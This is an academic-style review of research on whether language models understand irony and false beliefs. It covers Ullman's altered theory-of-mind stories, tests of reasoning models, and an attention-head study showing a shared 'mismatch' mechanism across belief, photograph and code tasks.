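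A stricter view is that the right process is attributing intentions as people do. Irony supports this view because Amy's irony differs from her lie in what she wants the listener to notice. The view would be wrong if some people or models interpreted irony reliably without being able to work out what others believe and want. Hu, Sosa and Ullman report that researchers disagree about this even for people, with some regarding pragmatics and theory of mind as closely linked and others as separate abilities. They suggest checking whether the models that do well on irony also do well on stories about false beliefs. A reader who can tell irony from lies must be using some information about what the speaker wants, but that doesn't mean the reader has to get it the way people do.

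Human pragmatics may be the wrong standard for models. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that theories in Grice's tradition rest on assumptions about human speakers that don't suit systems built to predict text. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, similarly reject what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that any strategy unlike ours can't be real competence. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use a different method. They consider human abilities a sensible place to start looking, but don't think a model has to match them to be competent.

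Gvoždiak's view seems right about how models process language but wrong about the target, which is the meaning the speaker intended. Irony is something people do, and a model that reads Amy's remark differently from the way she meant it has misread it, whatever its architecture. Comparing models with people has also been fairly useful so far. The larger models of 2022 were less confident on the irony items that people found hard, which would be surprising if human pragmatics had nothing to do with how models read. Gvoždiak's view would have better support if theories about people regularly failed to predict which items models get wrong.

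Gvoždiak prefers probabilistic pragmatics, and in particular the Rational Speech Act framework. In this framework, the listener asks how likely the speaker would have been to choose these words for each possible aim:

P(aim | remark) ∝ P(remark | aim) × P(aim)

This is an odd choice for a less human-centred alternative, because researchers developed it to explain how people communicate, and it works by reasoning about the speaker's mind. It also still requires considering intentions. If Amy is equally likely to say "superb" whether she wants to joke or to deceive, the remark doesn't help to decide between the two, so the listener has to consider how likely each aim is when someone is talking to a strict director.

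Gvoždiak's other complaints are easier to accept. One is that researchers treat a single model as AI in general, or a single language as language in general. The published version, *Pragmatics beyond Humans* (2026), adds that models can take in more text while sharing less of a situation with the people they talk to. Friends often recognise each other's irony from things nobody has written down, which a longer prompt doesn't supply.

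### Small changes to stories about false beliefs

Researchers have argued most about how models reach correct answers when the subject is theory of mind. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 answered questions about stories involving false beliefs as well as nine-year-old children do. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate.

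In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that Sam no longer had any reason to believe the label. GPT-3.5 still mostly answered that Sam believed it.

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it's popcorn | 97% |
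| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

The results also depended on the question. When the story with the transparent bag ended with "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn. Ullman initially reported the opposite, apparently because of an extra space in the prompt.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to multiplication. It has probably memorised the small products. This is a good argument against averaging, but it doesn't show what the failure means. Many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads but right on paper. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something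 else about the task may have caused it.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues looked for such causes in a similar set of stories about transparent containers. They spelled out one inference at a time and tested two models from 2023. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
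| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

GPT-4 also scored 27% when the story added that she recognised what was written on the *label*, so the extra length can't explain the jump to 90%. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 mainly failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise the contents. This identifies the problem well but hardly excuses the failure, because knowing that people recognise what they look at is knowledge about minds.

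Ullman's 2025 review with Hu and Sosa is more cautious about such failures. A model can answer correctly without understanding the story. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. It may also have seen the published failures in training. But a story's wording can also cause errors that don't reflect a lack of understanding. In one altered story, a hard drive's label "confusingly" says "video files". The word "confusingly" leads the reader to expect a confused character, but the answer key says that she isn't confused. Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on altered stories, though still much better than the models.

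### What robustness shows

By 2026, some of Ullman's changes no longer gave models much trouble. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on seven of the changes, in case the models had seen the originals in training. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all reasoning models from 2025, with two questions per story. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with its reasoning mode on and 7 with it off. The other three scored between 9 and 9.5.

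The remaining failures came almost entirely from two stories about a moved object. In one, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain view. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. de Haan and colleagues suggest that the story is hard for a system that can't picture the scene. That is at best part of the explanation, because the same models correctly judged what a character believes about a mislabelled transparent container. Claude's own words suggest that it recognised a famous type of story and gave the usual answer. (The answer is also less silly than it looks, since Adu might well glance at the chest first.)

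Reasoning didn't help with everything. In one sarcasm story, a boy cleaning the kitchen spills a bag of flour everywhere. His father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude considered sarcasm while reasoning, then decided that the father hadn't noticed the mess. With reasoning off, Claude got full marks on the sarcasm stories.

A larger study found no general advantage for reasoning models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, worse on another, and had mixed results on the third, which asks about beliefs about beliefs. On the third, o3's accuracy fell from 84% with the least reasoning to 69% with the most. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning tends to collapse. But they limited most answers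 to 2,048 tokens, very roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters, and DeepSeek R1's errors cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so some of the collapse may be due to the model reaching the token limit.

De Haan and colleagues think reasoning made the models better at finding answers that were already within their reach, but didn't give them a new kind of social reasoning. Passing newly written stories counts against simple memorisation, but it doesn't show which process produced the answers, because a sufficiently broad rule of thumb can also be robust. Stability isn't always good either. The models that rated Amy's remark as highly ironic whoever was listening were extremely stable, but a good reader would have changed the rating because the listener matters to the irony, while ignoring irrelevant changes.

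A model that correctly says what someone believes may still not act on that answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes literal theory of mind, predicting in words what someone thinks, from functional theory of mind, acting on that prediction. For example, a model could correctly explain that a customer's "Great service!" was sarcastic and then thank the customer for the compliment.

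### Looking inside two models

If the process matters, researchers can look for it directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B (both 2023), in which simple classifiers could use the models' internal activity to identify both what a character believed and what was actually true. But a model can hold information without using it to answer.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested how two 2024 models solve such a task. They studied Qwen2.5-14B and, in less detail, Gemma-2-27B. In one version of a story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. In the other version, Alice watches him move it. The model has to say where Alice would go to find the truck.

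The researchers looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They took one head's output from one story, put it into another, and measured how far the model's preference moved:

effect = (alternative − original) after the swap − (alternative − original) before it

"Alternative" and "original" are the model's raw scores for the two answers. If "Juniper Lane" scores 6 points lower than "Elm Avenue" before the swap and 2 points lower after it, the effect is 4.

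A head might carry the answer or the fact that Alice's belief is out of date (the mismatch). The researchers separated these by exchanging the streets in some stories, so that Elm Avenue was the right answer whether or not her belief was out of date. Swapping in a head that carries only the answer then changes nothing, while swapping in one that carries the mismatch pushes the model towards the other street. In Qwen, heads that track the mismatch were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and heads that retrieve the answer were in layers 36 to 46. When both the mismatch and the answer changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects when each changed alone (the correlation was 0.98 in Qwen and 0.99 in Gemma).

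The two control tasks don't involve beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the truck appears in the picture. In the other, which uses Python, b keeps its old values when a changes if the code says "b = a.copy()", but b changes too if the code says "b = a", because both names then refer to the same list. Many of the same heads mattered in all three tasks. The pattern for beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for code.

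Sahin and colleagues then extracted the average "mismatch" signal from each task and added it to 22 heads during the other tasks. The table shows how strongly each signal moved the answers, as a percentage of the effect the task's own signal had.

| Source of the signal | Belief questions | Photograph questions | Code questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
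| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A signal from photographs changed answers about Alice's beliefs as much as a signal from beliefs did. When the researchers shuffled the same signals among the heads, the effect almost disappeared. The sharing is uneven, though, and "domain-general" describes the first column better than the other two. In a final test, removing the signal made the later heads attend more to the truck's current location than to its old one, which suggests that the signal may direct their attention.

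The stories had only three plots and two possible answers each, and the study doesn't rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs. People may process beliefs differently, since one region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Many researchers take this as a sign of a specialised mechanism, though others dispute it.

### What a test for irony would have to separate

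Sahin and colleagues studied false beliefs. They didn't study irony, and they didn't test whether the same heads help models to attribute intentions. An ironic remark involves more than one mismatch, so a similar study of irony would need at least four versions of the opera story:

| | Do the words fit the events? | Do they fit Amy's belief? | Does she want the listener to notice that she doesn't mean it? |
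|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere praise after a good show | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amy wrongly thinks a bad show went well | No | Yes | No |
| Amy lies to the director | No | No | No |
| Amy is ironic with Cathy | No | No | Yes |

Each row differs from the one above it in a single column, so a researcher could look for attention heads that respond to each difference. The last step matters most. If the researcher moves the output of some heads from the lie into the ironic story, the model should stop calling Amy ironic but still answer correctly that the show went badly and that she knows it.

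The controls would have to include open falsehoods without a mocking attitude, such as an actor's lines or a game in which everyone says the opposite of what they mean. They should also include irony without a falsehood, like the mother's remark about her child's messy room. The researcher would also have to vary the answer labels, because the heads might only be tracking the word "ironic".

Such a study could also help explain why the models in the opera experiment correctly identified what Amy wanted but still called her lie ironic. If strengthening their internal signal for her intention changed the irony rating, the signal would have been reaching the judgment too weakly. If it changed only their answers about her intention, the models would probably be using a definition of irony that doesn't include intention.

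### Is a mismatch detector a shortcut?

In the food truck story, most of the task is noticing that Alice's information is out of date, so a mechanism that treats her belief like an old photograph isn't necessarily a cheat. A person who thinks "she last saw it on Elm Avenue" is doing something similar. Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as grasping how things are connected. On that view, a mechanism that covers beliefs, pictures and code is better evidence of understanding than one that works only for stories about Alice. They also require an internal representation to play a causal role in the model's behaviour, and the mismatch signal does.

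The same mechanism would be a shortcut if a model used it alone to detect irony. It would flag the lie and the honest mistake as ironic, and it might miss the mother in the messy room. So whether it counts as a shortcut depends on the task and on what else the model does with the result. The statistical signature of machine-written sarcasm, by contrast, has nothing to do with irony and couldn't be part of understanding it. Beckmann and Queloz expect rough rules and better mechanisms to coexist in one model, which would explain why a model can interpret one story well and then misread the next.

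### Do people meet the standard?

Few people would qualify as understanding irony if that required getting every pair right, by the right process, under every wording. The participants who read the opera stories were worse than every model at telling ironic stories from the rest, judged against the answer key, and nobody checked which process those participants used.

Ullman treats people and models differently because we already have good grounds to think that other people's minds work roughly like ours, and because children learn from far less text than a model does. A test can therefore be valid for children and still prove little about a machine. This is a good reason to test models on more kinds of story and to examine how the models work internally, but it doesn't justify demanding a perfect score from models while excusing people's mistakes as carelessness.

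A fairer comparison is whether people's and models' judgments respond to the same things. When the story made it clear that Amy was lying, people became much less likely to call her ironic, while the models' ratings changed far less. People made plenty of mistakes, but their idea of irony evidently included what the speaker wants.
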